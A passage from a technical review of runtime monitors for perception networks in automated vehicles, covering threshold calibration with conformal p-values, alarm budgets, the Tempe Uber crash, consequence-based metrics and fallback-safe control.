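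The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues includes a monitor by Klingner and co-workers that compares the edges of objects in the camera image, the distance map and the segmentation. The monitor treats an object as suspicious if its outline differs between the three. Striped surfaces might be difficult for the monitor because they have many edges of their own.

The Florida researchers instead addressed the cause. They changed conventional algorithms to recognize repeated patterns so that they don't choose a wrong distance. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle.

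Attackers can also aim for ordinary values. Dietterich and Guyer predict that existing attack methods could easily raise the logit of one known class, which would hide an unfamiliar object from a monitor that flags inputs when their top logit is too low.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, then switched repeatedly between the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

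Each of these labels was ordinary, so a monitor that checked them separately would not have rejected any of them. According to the NTSB, the software couldn't label anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Every time the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. Herzberg was walking towards the car's path, but the software therefore often treated her as a stationary object beside the lane, which is also an ordinary output.

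The visible sign of the failure was the sequence of labels. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so an alarm after three seconds of changing labels would have come about 50 metres before the impact. The car needed 25 metres to stop at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, so a check on label stability could have given enough warning if the system had responded by braking.

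The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also criticized the company's safety management, so the changing labels were only part of what went wrong.

### Signs and suitable monitors

| Failure | Visible sign | Suitable monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit, 32-bit numbers | Activations far above their range | Range check that resets them to zero |
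| Flipped bit, eight-bit integers | Activations at the edge of a fixed range | Error-correcting memory; range checks don't help |
| Noise, blur or low contrast | Small shifts in many activations | Quantile monitor or image check |
| Unfamiliar object unlike any known class | Often fewer active units, sometimes a few very strong ones | Lower limit on the top logit, tested on the network in use |
| Unfamiliar object resembling a known class | Often none in the logits or probabilities | Comparison of activations with class averages (open) |
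| Familiar object with the wrong label | Narrow lead for the winning class | Threshold on the softmax probability |
| Missed object | Often none | Monitor trained on misses, or a second sensor (open) |
| Distorted distance | Ordinary distance, but an implausible shape or a jump | Plausibility rules or a second sensor (open) |
| Unstable label | Ordinary labels that keep changing | Check over time |

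Developers could settle much of the uncertainty about missed objects by publishing the scores their detectors gave at the position of each missed road user and the scores they gave for empty road. If most missed pedestrians score between 0.3 and 0.6 and empty road scores near zero, a second, lower threshold could detect many of them. If both score near zero, the vehicle needs another sensor or a monitor that reads earlier layers.

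Most of the evidence on unfamiliar objects comes from classifiers of single photographs. A more useful test would train one driving detector in several ways and record the activations inside each bounding box for objects such as carriages, overturned lorries and fallen loads. Researchers studying distorted distances would need to publish both the false and the true distance for every image. Engineers could then check how often a shape rule, a speed check or a radar comparison would have caught the error before the car braked.

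## Whether thresholds set on development data hold in deployment

A monitor catches a failure only if the failure moves the monitored value past a threshold. Developers choose that threshold before the vehicle enters service, using data they collected under particular conditions. Most published results are reported without choosing a threshold. AUROC, for example, summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so a high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but not that developers can find it in advance.

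### Four ways to set a threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to take the largest value in a set of reference recordings. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, did this for a small robot that follows a taped track by camera. Their monitor mirrors each image left to right and runs the network on both versions, which should produce opposite steering angles. The score is the gap between the expected and actual angles for the mirrored image. They set the threshold 10% above the largest score from seven normal laps. They didn't fit a distribution because the scores of some monitors in their comparison didn't follow any standard one.

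Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts a fixed share of familiar inputs or correct outputs, usually 95%. With 1,000 correct outputs from development, the threshold is roughly the 50th-highest score. This limits false alarms but not misses. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report that such thresholds let through between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar images in a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

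Developers who have labelled errors can instead try every threshold and keep the one that performs best on them. A common measure is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

Conformal p-values turn a score into a rank. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new score with n scores from ordinary data that the developers held back from training. If higher scores are stranger, the p-value is

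p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If three of 999 held-out scores are at least as high as the new score, p is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.4%. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 1% or less will do so for at most 1% of ordinary inputs on average, whatever the distribution of the scores.

Using the largest held-out value as the threshold is the same as raising an alarm only at the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). Setting the threshold to accept 95% of held-out values is nearly the same as raising an alarm at p-values up to 5%. Of these methods, only tuning on labelled errors uses information about failures.

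### How often an ordinary value exceeds the maximum

A new value exceeds the maximum of n held-out values with probability 1/(n + 1) if all n + 1 values are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The values don't have to be independent. If ties are possible, the probability can be lower.

A box with d units has 2d limits, and the chance of crossing at least one of them can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most

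2d/(n + 1)

The last hidden layer of Henzinger and colleagues' traffic-sign network has 84 units, each with a lower and an upper limit. With 6,000 held-out images of the class, the bound is 168/6,001, or 2.8%. It holds regardless of how the units depend on one another. If every unit's recorded minimum is zero and the layer can't produce negative values, only the 84 upper limits matter and the bound falls to 1.4%. With only 1,000 images, the bound for all 168 limits is 16.8%, which helps explain why Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge their boxes for traffic signs.

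These rates are averages over all the held-out sets developers might have collected, and Bates and colleagues warn that some developers will have an "unlucky" set. If the threshold is the maximum of n independent values, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above r is (1 − r)^n. For one limit and 6,000 values, the average rate is 0.017%, but one developer in twenty will have a rate above 0.05%, three times the average. Luck matters less for a threshold that accepts 95% of 1,000 values, where 19 developers in 20 will have a true false-alarm rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of developers, such as 95%, though a monitor that uses them may detect fewer outliers.

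### Ranges from the network's own training data

The rank argument fails if the n values come from the network's training images. Training adjusts the weights to fit those images, so the network's values for them can differ systematically from its values for new images of the same kind. The ResNet-34 that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified only 0.25% of its training images but 6.3% of new ones. A softmax threshold that accepts 95% of the training images would probably reject well over 5% of new images, because the network is more confident about images it was trained on. Activation ranges set on training images can be too narrow for the same reason.

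Box monitors usually take their ranges from training images. An alarm then still means that no training image produced such values, but 2d/(n + 1) is no longer an upper bound on the false alarm rate. To restore the bound, developers have to set the ranges with images that they use neither to train the network nor to choose its settings. Setting images aside is difficult for rare classes, where every image is also useful for training.

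In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) monitored a network that estimates the distance to a stopped car for an emergency braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. They used 8,160 images to train the network and the monitor, then generated another 2,040 images only for calculating p-values.

### An alarm budget

At ten images a second, a camera delivers 36,000 images an hour, so even a low false-alarm rate per image produces many alarms.

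| Threshold | False alarms per image | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of correct outputs | 5% | 1,800 |
| Box with 168 limits from 6,000 held-out images | Up to 2.8% | Up to about 1,000 |
| One limit at the maximum of 6,000 held-out images | 0.017% | 6 |
| Set to meet a budget of one false alarm in 1,000 hours | 0.000003% | 0.001 |

A thousand hours of driving produce 36 million images, so the last row requires a false alarm rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per image. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the vehicle responds to them, but 1,800 an hour would be too many for almost any response that a passenger notices.

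Developers would need about 36 million exchangeable held-out images, or 1,000 hours of driving, to meet this budget with a single limit set at the observed maximum. They would need 168 times as many images to guarantee it for a box with 168 limits. A tail model can extrapolate from less data, but its estimate of the tail's shape is very uncertain.

Another option is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious images in a row, but this removes few false alarms if the same object makes a long run of images suspicious. Requiring six in a row would delay the alarm by only half a second. If each ordinary image had an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious, the probability of six in a row would be 0.05⁶, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget. But consecutive images aren't independent. If each odd-looking lorry or similar object made 20 images in a row suspicious, the 1,800 suspicious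 images an hour would come from about 90 separate events, and nearly all of them would still set off the alarm.

### Counting drives instead of images

Correlation also weakens the rank argument, because a new image from today's drive is not exchangeable with thousands of images from a few earlier drives. Today's images share the same weather, light and road, so their outputs may all be higher than any in the earlier recordings.

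Developers can apply the argument to whole drives instead, by keeping only the highest score from each. If the drives are exchangeable, the next drive's highest score exceeds those of n earlier drives with probability 1/(n + 1). Ayerdi and colleagues used seven laps, which contain roughly 2,500 images but count as only seven observations here. If the laps are exchangeable, the next normal lap would have had a one-in-eight chance of setting off an alarm if they hadn't added a margin.

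With the 10% margin, the mirror check raised no false alarms on 30 further laps of the same track, though with so few laps the true rate could be almost one in ten. On a second track, with broken lines and an extra line inside the circuit, the same threshold caused three false alarms in 35 laps. The margin must also be small enough for the check to detect real failures. When Ayerdi and colleagues corrupted the images until the robot left the track, the check gave a warning in 35% of the recordings on the original track and 65% on the second.

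### Adding up evidence over time

Requiring a fixed number of suspicious images treats a p-value of 4% the same as one of 0.01%. Cai and Koutsoukos use a martingale, which works like a gambler's running stake in a fair game. After each image, the monitor multiplies the stake by

ε · p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, as they should be for ordinary data, the average multiplier is 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. A long run of small p-values makes it grow very quickly. Cai and Koutsoukos average over all values of ε so that they don't have to choose one.

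In a fair game that starts with a stake of 1, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Developers could use this bound to set the threshold without any examples of failure, but the guarantee fails when images are correlated. If a mildly odd scene gives a p-value of 0.05 for 20 consecutive images, the monitor counts the same event 20 times. Each image multiplies the stake by about 2.24, so together they multiply it by almost 10 million.

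Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the stake would keep growing even on ordinary driving images. One version of their monitor therefore uses only a sliding window of the latest 5 to 20 images. Another uses a generative network to produce several variations of the current image and calculates a p-value for each. But the variations share whatever is odd about the original, so they don't provide independent evidence either. In one normal run, the generative network reproduced a speed-limit sign badly, which raised the stake more in this version than in the sliding-window version.

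The version with generated variations also keeps a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to avoid alarms from such brief peaks. For each image, it adds the logarithm of the stake to the sum and subtracts a fixed allowance, resetting the sum to zero if it would become negative. With an allowance of 6 and an alarm threshold of 156, a log-stake of 14 on every image raises the sum by 8 each time and triggers an alarm after 20 images. A single peak of 14 adds only 8, which the next few normal images cancel.

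The monitors were tested in 200 simulated approaches to a stopped car. In 92 of these, the rain became heavier than in any training image. In one of those runs, it threw the distance estimate off by almost 11 metres and caused a collision. The monitors raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 normal runs, depending on the settings, and missed none of the 92 runs with heavy rain. The average delay was 12 to 21 images, or about 0.6 to 1 second at the simulator's 20 images a second. A car at 97 km/h travels 27 metres in one second.

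These results are far from enough to show that the monitor meets an alarm budget. A typical normal run lasted about seven seconds, so the 108 runs total less than 13 minutes of driving. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the alarm thresholds by searching for values that gave a short average delay, apparently on the same runs.

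Combining many p-values is risky even when the images are independent, because the p-values are all calculated from the same held-out set. If that set happens to contain too few high scores, every new p-value is slightly too small, and the error accumulates. Bates and colleagues calculated that when there are three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, has a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. With 2,040 held-out images, a camera taking ten images a second would reach that ratio in about ten minutes, which is another reason to keep the window short.

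### When ordinary conditions change

The rank argument offers no protection when the ordinary data themselves change. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, measured how far a false-alarm rate can drift. They trained networks to identify ten types of military vehicle in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. Their monitor measures the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbour among the training images, using the network's last hidden layer. They set the threshold so that 1% of the training images would exceed it, then tested four networks that differed only in their random starting weights:

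| Test images | Rejected | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Real radar images | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Simulated images without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |

On new images of the same kind, the monitor rejected slightly more than the intended 1%. This may be because the threshold was set on training images, but the new images also showed the vehicles from a slightly higher angle. On real images, the monitor rejected at least 15 times as many as intended. Some of these rejections were useful, because the networks classified the accepted images correctly more often than the rejected ones.

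The monitor rejected between half and nine-tenths of the images without noise, even though these were easier for a person to read and the networks classified nearly all of them correctly. One network was more accurate on the images the monitor rejected (91.7%) than on those it accepted (83.2%). A monitor for a driving network trained mostly on rainy images could have a similar problem in clear weather.

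### Tuning on failures that developers can foresee

If developers can't rely on ordinary data alone, they might add examples of failures when they set the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this idea most thoroughly, in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. Like Guérin and colleagues, they used three sets of small images with two networks for each, and tested monitors on the networks' errors. They applied four monitoring methods to each network (the box monitor, the Mahalanobis distance, the highest softmax probability and the energy score), which gave 24 monitors.

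Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time: new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, three of each. For every monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues chose the threshold on four different tuning sets:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the actual threat
- ordinary images and the eight other threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

Each threshold was then tested on separate ordinary images and separate examples of the actual threat, for a total of 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 runs.

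The threshold with the highest F1 was chosen at first, and in 116 of the 864 runs the resulting monitor rejected everything. This can happen when a tuning set consists mostly of errors. If 80% of its images are errors, a monitor that rejects every image has 100% recall and 80% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.89. A much more useful monitor with 80% recall and 95% precision has an F1 of only 0.87.

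Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to repeat images from the smaller group, whether errors or correct outputs, until the two groups were roughly balanced, and then maximize F1. The other was to maximize the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero because it accepts no correct outputs. Thresholds chosen with balanced F1 generally caught more errors, while those chosen with the g-mean raised fewer false alarms.

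Tuning the threshold on ordinary images and examples of the actual threat worked best for both remedies. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse. With those eight in the tuning set, including the actual threat made no significant difference, because its examples were too small a part of the set to affect the threshold much.

Developers who don't know the threat must tune on either ordinary images alone or ordinary images with unrelated threats. Ordinary images alone did better with the g-mean but worse with balanced F1, so Dang and colleagues compared the two tuning sets using the better remedy for each. Ordinary images alone were clearly better when judged by the g-mean, and there was no significant difference when judged by F1. Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images alone with the g-mean when the threat is unknown.

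They illustrate the differences with the Mahalanobis monitor on a CIFAR-10 network under an adversarial attack. They picked this case because the thresholds varied so much in quality, so it shows how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is:

| Tuning set | Balanced F1: errors caught | Balanced F1: correct outputs rejected | G-mean: errors caught | G-mean: correct outputs rejected |
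|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 97% | 45% | 91% | 32% |
| With the actual threat | 91% | 32% | 88% | 29% |
| With other threats | 94% | 35% | 61% | 16% |

The AUROC is 84.8% in every row because the scores are the same and only the threshold changes. With the g-mean, the unrelated threats raised the threshold too far. They included altered images that the network still classified correctly despite very unusual scores, and the tuning favored thresholds that did not reject them.

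Dang and colleagues also tested the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct outputs. It raised fewer false alarms than the g-mean thresholds but caught fewer errors, and it scored worse on both F1 and the g-mean. The g-mean is still unsuitable for setting thresholds in a car, because every g-mean threshold in the example rejects at least 16% of correct outputs, which is more than one false alarm a second at ten images a second. F1 and the g-mean both give false alarms and misses fixed weights, whereas an alarm budget puts a hard limit on false alarms.

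The main statistical tests compare ranks, so they show which tuning set gave better results more consistently, but not how much better. The ordinary images used for tuning and testing came from the same collections. In a vehicle, ordinary conditions would change too, so the results probably overstate how well the thresholds would work there, even those that Dang and colleagues tuned without knowing the threat.

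### Tuning for one threat at the expense of others

Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, present a tool that automates such tuning. It contains 19 monitors and searches for settings that detect a chosen kind of unusual input while still accepting a minimum share of ordinary ones. In one test on a network for handwritten digits, they tuned four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits:

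| Monitor | Ordinary digits rejected | Photographs rejected | Noisy digits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Energy score | 3% | 17% | 8% |
| Gaussian intervals | 29% | 99% | 29% |
| ODIN (a modified softmax score) | 17% | 2% | 19% |

The Gaussian monitor detected nearly every photograph, but it rejected noisy digits no more often than clean ones. The box monitor failed completely on the photographs it was meant to detect. The tool chose these settings by random search, so a better search might have found better ones. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors for Japanese characters instead, the box monitor outperformed the others on most noisy and altered digits. A threshold that suits one threat can therefore suit another poorly, and an overall average would hide this.

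A monitor's results can also depend on the computer that runs it. In one study, numbers calculated on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor differed by up to a millionth. Differences that small are usually harmless, but the Mahalanobis distance calculation greatly magnified them. On digits with inverted colours, the monitor's AUROC was 100% on the graphics processor and 12% on the ordinary one. Developers who calibrate a monitor on a workstation should therefore repeat the test on the vehicle's own computer.

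### Resetting thresholds after deployment

The simplest way to keep adjusting the threshold as conditions change in service is to hold the alarm rate constant, for example by raising the threshold whenever the monitor rejects more than 1% of recent images. Like refitting a tail model in service, this can hide a gradual failure. If dirt builds up on the lens until the network gets a third of its outputs wrong, the rule will raise the threshold until the monitor again rejects only 1% of images, and nearly all the errors will pass.

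Checking each alarm by hand reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If engineers extend the box whenever a flagged output turns out to be correct, the box can only grow. They don't review the outputs that the monitor accepts, so they find no evidence that the box should be smaller.

Yamada and colleagues address this problem by also checking a random sample of accepted inputs. At first, their system sends every input to a person, who labels it as familiar or unfamiliar. Later, the person sees all the rejected inputs but only a fraction of the accepted ones. If that fraction is one in ten, each unfamiliar input found among the accepted ones counts ten times, to account for those nobody checked. The system estimates the miss rate from these labels, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and chooses the most permissive threshold that keeps the total below a limit such as 5%. It also retrains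 the scoring function from time to time.

Yamada and colleagues prove that the miss rate stays below the limit with high probability, but only while the familiar and unfamiliar inputs each keep the same distribution. After a change, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system has collected enough new labels. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires more than 30,000 labelled unfamiliar inputs, all collected since the last retraining, before it allows any threshold at a 5% limit. A hospital with a steady stream of scans might eventually collect that many, but a car maker would struggle to do so for rare sights such as overturned lorries.

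Rare failures also make the random checks inefficient. If the monitor wrongly accepts one image in 100,000 and people check 1% of accepted images, they will find on average one such error per 10 million accepted images, or about one every 280 hours of driving.

Some systems can get labels without people, because the truth becomes known a moment later. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict how close a simulated car will come to an obstacle over the next five time steps, and raise an alarm if the prediction minus a safety margin falls below a set distance. Five steps later, the monitor can compare the prediction with what happened. It then updates δ_t, the error rate that the margin currently allows:

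δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target error rate, 10% in the tests, and γ is the step size, 0.005. The error e_t is 1 if the car came closer than the prediction minus the margin, and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each step without an error raises it by 0.0005. Nine steps without an error therefore offset one error, which keeps the long-run error rate near 10%.

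This guarantee needs no assumption about how conditions change, which is a major advantage over ordinary conformal p-values. But it covers only the long-run average error rate. With these settings, the average is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 steps, or half an hour at ten steps a second. Errors may come in runs both before and after that point. Lin and colleagues also train additional predictors on new examples, because otherwise the margin can become so wide in unfamiliar conditions that the monitor raises too many false alarms.

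The method has two weaknesses as a perception monitor. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has access to the true positions of the car and all obstacles. If the perception network supplies those positions and misses a pedestrian, the positions later used to check the prediction omit the pedestrian too, so the monitor records a success and narrows its margin. Successful alarms can have a similar effect. If the car brakes after an alarm and avoids the obstacle, it stays further away than predicted, which the monitor also records as a success.

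A manufacturer could limit the damage from a bad update by running the original threshold alongside the new one. If the two often flag different outputs, engineers should investigate before they accept the new threshold. They should also base updates on a source that doesn't make the same errors as the network, such as a second sensor or labels from people who look at the raw images.

### A test that would settle the question

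None of these experiments measures false alarms and misses over a long period on real roads for a driving detector whose threshold was set beforehand and left fixed. A manufacturer could run such a test with data that its fleet already collects. Its engineers would set thresholds by all four methods on recordings from some cities and seasons, publish them, and then run every version silently in cars elsewhere. They would have people label all the alarms and a random sample of accepted images, and report the results separately for night, rain, each camera model and each city.

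To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the cars would have to drive about 3,000 hours without any. A hundred cars could do this in 30 hours each, although they should spread those hours over many days and places to vary the conditions. Measuring recall would probably take much longer, because the engineers would need several hundred confirmed errors.

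Engineers could use the same cars to compare fixed thresholds with updated ones. They would gradually add blur or simulated dirt to copies of the recorded images until the detector began to miss road users. If the updated monitor stopped raising alarms while the fixed one continued, the updates would have moved its thresholds too far to detect the failure.

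## What alarms gain and cost in a working vehicle

A silent test in a fleet can show how often a monitor's alarms coincide with errors, but not whether acting on the alarms would have made the vehicle safer. Recall and precision don't measure this because they count a missed pedestrian the same as a tree mistaken for a street lamp. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change the car's behaviour.

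Recall and precision also do not measure whether an alarm comes at a useful time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) analyses a driving system with a tracker that keeps track of an object until the detector has missed it in nine images in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. At ten images a second, the fourteen misses take 1.4 seconds. An alarm after the first miss is usually unnecessary because the tracker still has the car, and an alarm after the fourteenth is too late, but a count of rejected errors scores both as successes.

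### Three measures of consequences

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does for the whole vehicle. They give each output a safety score S for what happens afterwards, and a mission score M for how far the vehicle gets with its task. They then average these differences over the test data:

- safety gain = S(network with monitor) − S(network alone)
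- residual hazard = S(perfect network) − S(network with monitor)
- availability cost = M(network alone) − M(network with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network alone, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same data. If all errors count equally, safety gain is the share of all outputs that are wrong and rejected, and dividing a monitor's safety gain by the network's error rate gives the monitor's recall. The runway detector's logit monitor has a safety gain of 0.040 (88 of 2,212 images), a residual hazard of 0.162 and an availability cost of 0.066.

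The measures become more informative when errors differ in severity. In an invented example, a network makes 100 errors in 1,000 separate situations. Ten would cause an accident and 90 are harmless. The car stops at every alarm, and each stop that prevents no accident counts as lost availability.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors rejected, of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless errors rejected, of 90 | 78 | 22 |
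| Correct outputs rejected, of 900 | 40 | 30 |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |
| Precision | 67% | 50% |
| Safety gain | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Residual hazard | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Availability cost | 0.118 | 0.052 |

Monitor A has higher recall and precision than monitor B, but it is worse on all three new measures. Stopping can also cause accidents, for example when the car behind can't brake in time. If one needless stop in 50 causes an accident as bad as the ones the monitors prevent, monitor A would prevent two accidents and cause 2.4 on average. Its safety gain would be negative, meaning the car would be safer without it. Monitor B would prevent eight accidents and cause about one.

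### The same monitor, scored by errors and by accidents

Guerin and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters in the CARLA driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. Their monitor checks the image's contrast and whether bounding boxes appear implausibly suddenly, and any alarm stops the car. They ran 53 simulations with smoke, sun flare, noise and other disturbances:

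| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor detected errors with a recall of about 76% and few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. The car stayed stopped after an alarm, so one early false alarm kept it still for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on and would lose less time. The safety result is probably optimistic because the simulated car stopped instantly, and it is based on only about eight accidents.

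The second test shows how a false alarm can directly reduce safety. A drone that has lost its position looks for a place to land, using a network that labels each pixel as road, building, vegetation and so on. The monitor re-examines each candidate landing zone at full resolution and rejects it if any pixel looks like road or building. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

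The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored on individual landing zones. When it was scored on where the drone finally landed, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with no better option than the parachute, and the safety gain was negative on some images.

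### Five monitors on driving images

Salvi and colleagues used the same three measures on BDD100K, a collection of ordinary driving images. Their monitors predict whether the detector YOLOv5 will miss an object, using the weather, the type of road, the time of day and five properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast. They do not use the detector's output.

Their own monitor learns fuzzy rules, which apply to a case to some degree instead of fully or not at all. It sorts the training images into groups and represents each group by a typical set of conditions. A new image at distance d from that typical set belongs to the group to the degree

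1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

where σ measures how widely the group spreads. An image at distance σ has a membership of 0.5, and one at twice that distance has 0.2. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable. Training on 6,127 images produced ten groups, two of which predicted misses. One of these was clear nights on city streets with poor visibility. People can read such rules, and Salvi and colleagues used them to write down the conditions in which the detector may operate.

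They then compared the fuzzy monitor with three standard classifiers and a random one on separate validation images. The table covers dangerous misses, meaning missed objects in the region directly ahead of the car. The last two columns follow from the three measures:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Dangerous misses caught | Other images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
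| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0% | 3% |

The detector made only about a dozen dangerous misses. The neural network caught about 11 of them, but to do so it rejected more than three quarters of the images on which the detector made no dangerous error. Rejecting 77% of images at random would have caught about ten.

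The fuzzy monitor tested by Salvi and colleagues caught none of the dangerous misses. When they counted every missed object, dangerous or not, its safety gain was 0.018 and its residual hazard 0.397. They conclude that the monitor reduces hazards without compromising availability, but their results support only the claim about availability. They argue that little gain was possible because the detector was already operating in favourable conditions, which is hard to accept when 40% of images still contained a missed object that the monitor did not flag.

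The sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be the same for every monitor, but it ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057 in the table, so the monitors may not all have processed the same images. The comparison is too small to rank the monitors and is best read as a warning about availability.

### Planning the fallback before the alarm

According to Ferreira and colleagues, the most common response to an alarm is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect network. Such a fallback is hard to build for perception, because without the network the vehicle may not know where it is or what surrounds it. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) solve part of this problem in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* by having the vehicle keep an escape plan ready at all times.

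The design starts with the perception error that the controller can tolerate. For an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane simulator, this bound was 1.3 metres sideways and 7 degrees of heading. The controller plans for any error inside the bound, so the monitor only has to detect larger ones. A wider bound means fewer alarms but more cautious driving.

They also define a recovery set, the situations in which the vehicle stays safe without its perception network, such as when an aircraft has stopped or a drone has landed in a field. At every step the controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set using only trusted measurements, such as speed. Both plans begin with the same command, so if the alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle can carry out the rest of the fallback plan.

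A simulated drone had to cross a road without landing on it. With this method, the drone slowed down and crossed only once it had a fallback plan that would take it to the far side even without vision. A second controller started looking for a fallback plan after the vision system failed, and the drone came down on the road.

The monitor's threshold comes from recorded failures. In each calibration run where the error exceeds the bound, the researchers save the anomaly score from the moment this first happens. With K such scores, the monitor compares a new score a with them:

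q = (1 + number of saved scores higher than a) / (K + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if q is at most 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen risk. (The full formula breaks ties at random.) The chance of missing the first excessive error is then at most δ + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of recorded failures. With 99 recorded failures and δ at 9%, the bound is 10%. Each run contributes one score, so correlation between consecutive images doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

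The perception network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the test runs added rain, snow and darkness. The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and rebuilds each image and rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

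This is the best result here for a monitor as part of a complete system. Any anomaly score can replace the autoencoder's, including the distance by which a value lies outside a box. A poor score causes more false alarms but leaves the guarantee intact. The guarantee assumes the same mix of conditions in calibration and in service, and it weakens as they diverge. Calibration also requires examples of failures, with ten being enough for a 10% limit and a million needed for a limit of one in a million.

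The aircraft had an easy fallback as well, because it could brake to a stop on an empty runway. A car in the fast lane of a motorway would need a plan for reaching the hard shoulder, and sensors it can trust while following that plan without the network. The method also doesn't let the vehicle return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Retraining the network under a fixed monitor

Manufacturers keep retraining their networks, so measuring once what share of hazards the monitor handles may not be enough. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show that multiplying the remaining share by each new version's hazard rate can give the wrong rate of unhandled hazards.

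Researchers trained a network in CARLA to drive from camera images and saved five versions during training. Their monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked obstacles with lidar and braked when one came too close for the car's speed. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and the researchers then replayed the recorded drives with it, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash.

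| Version and traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, normal | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Version 2, normal | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Version 5, normal | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Version 2, twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Version 5, twice the vehicles | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

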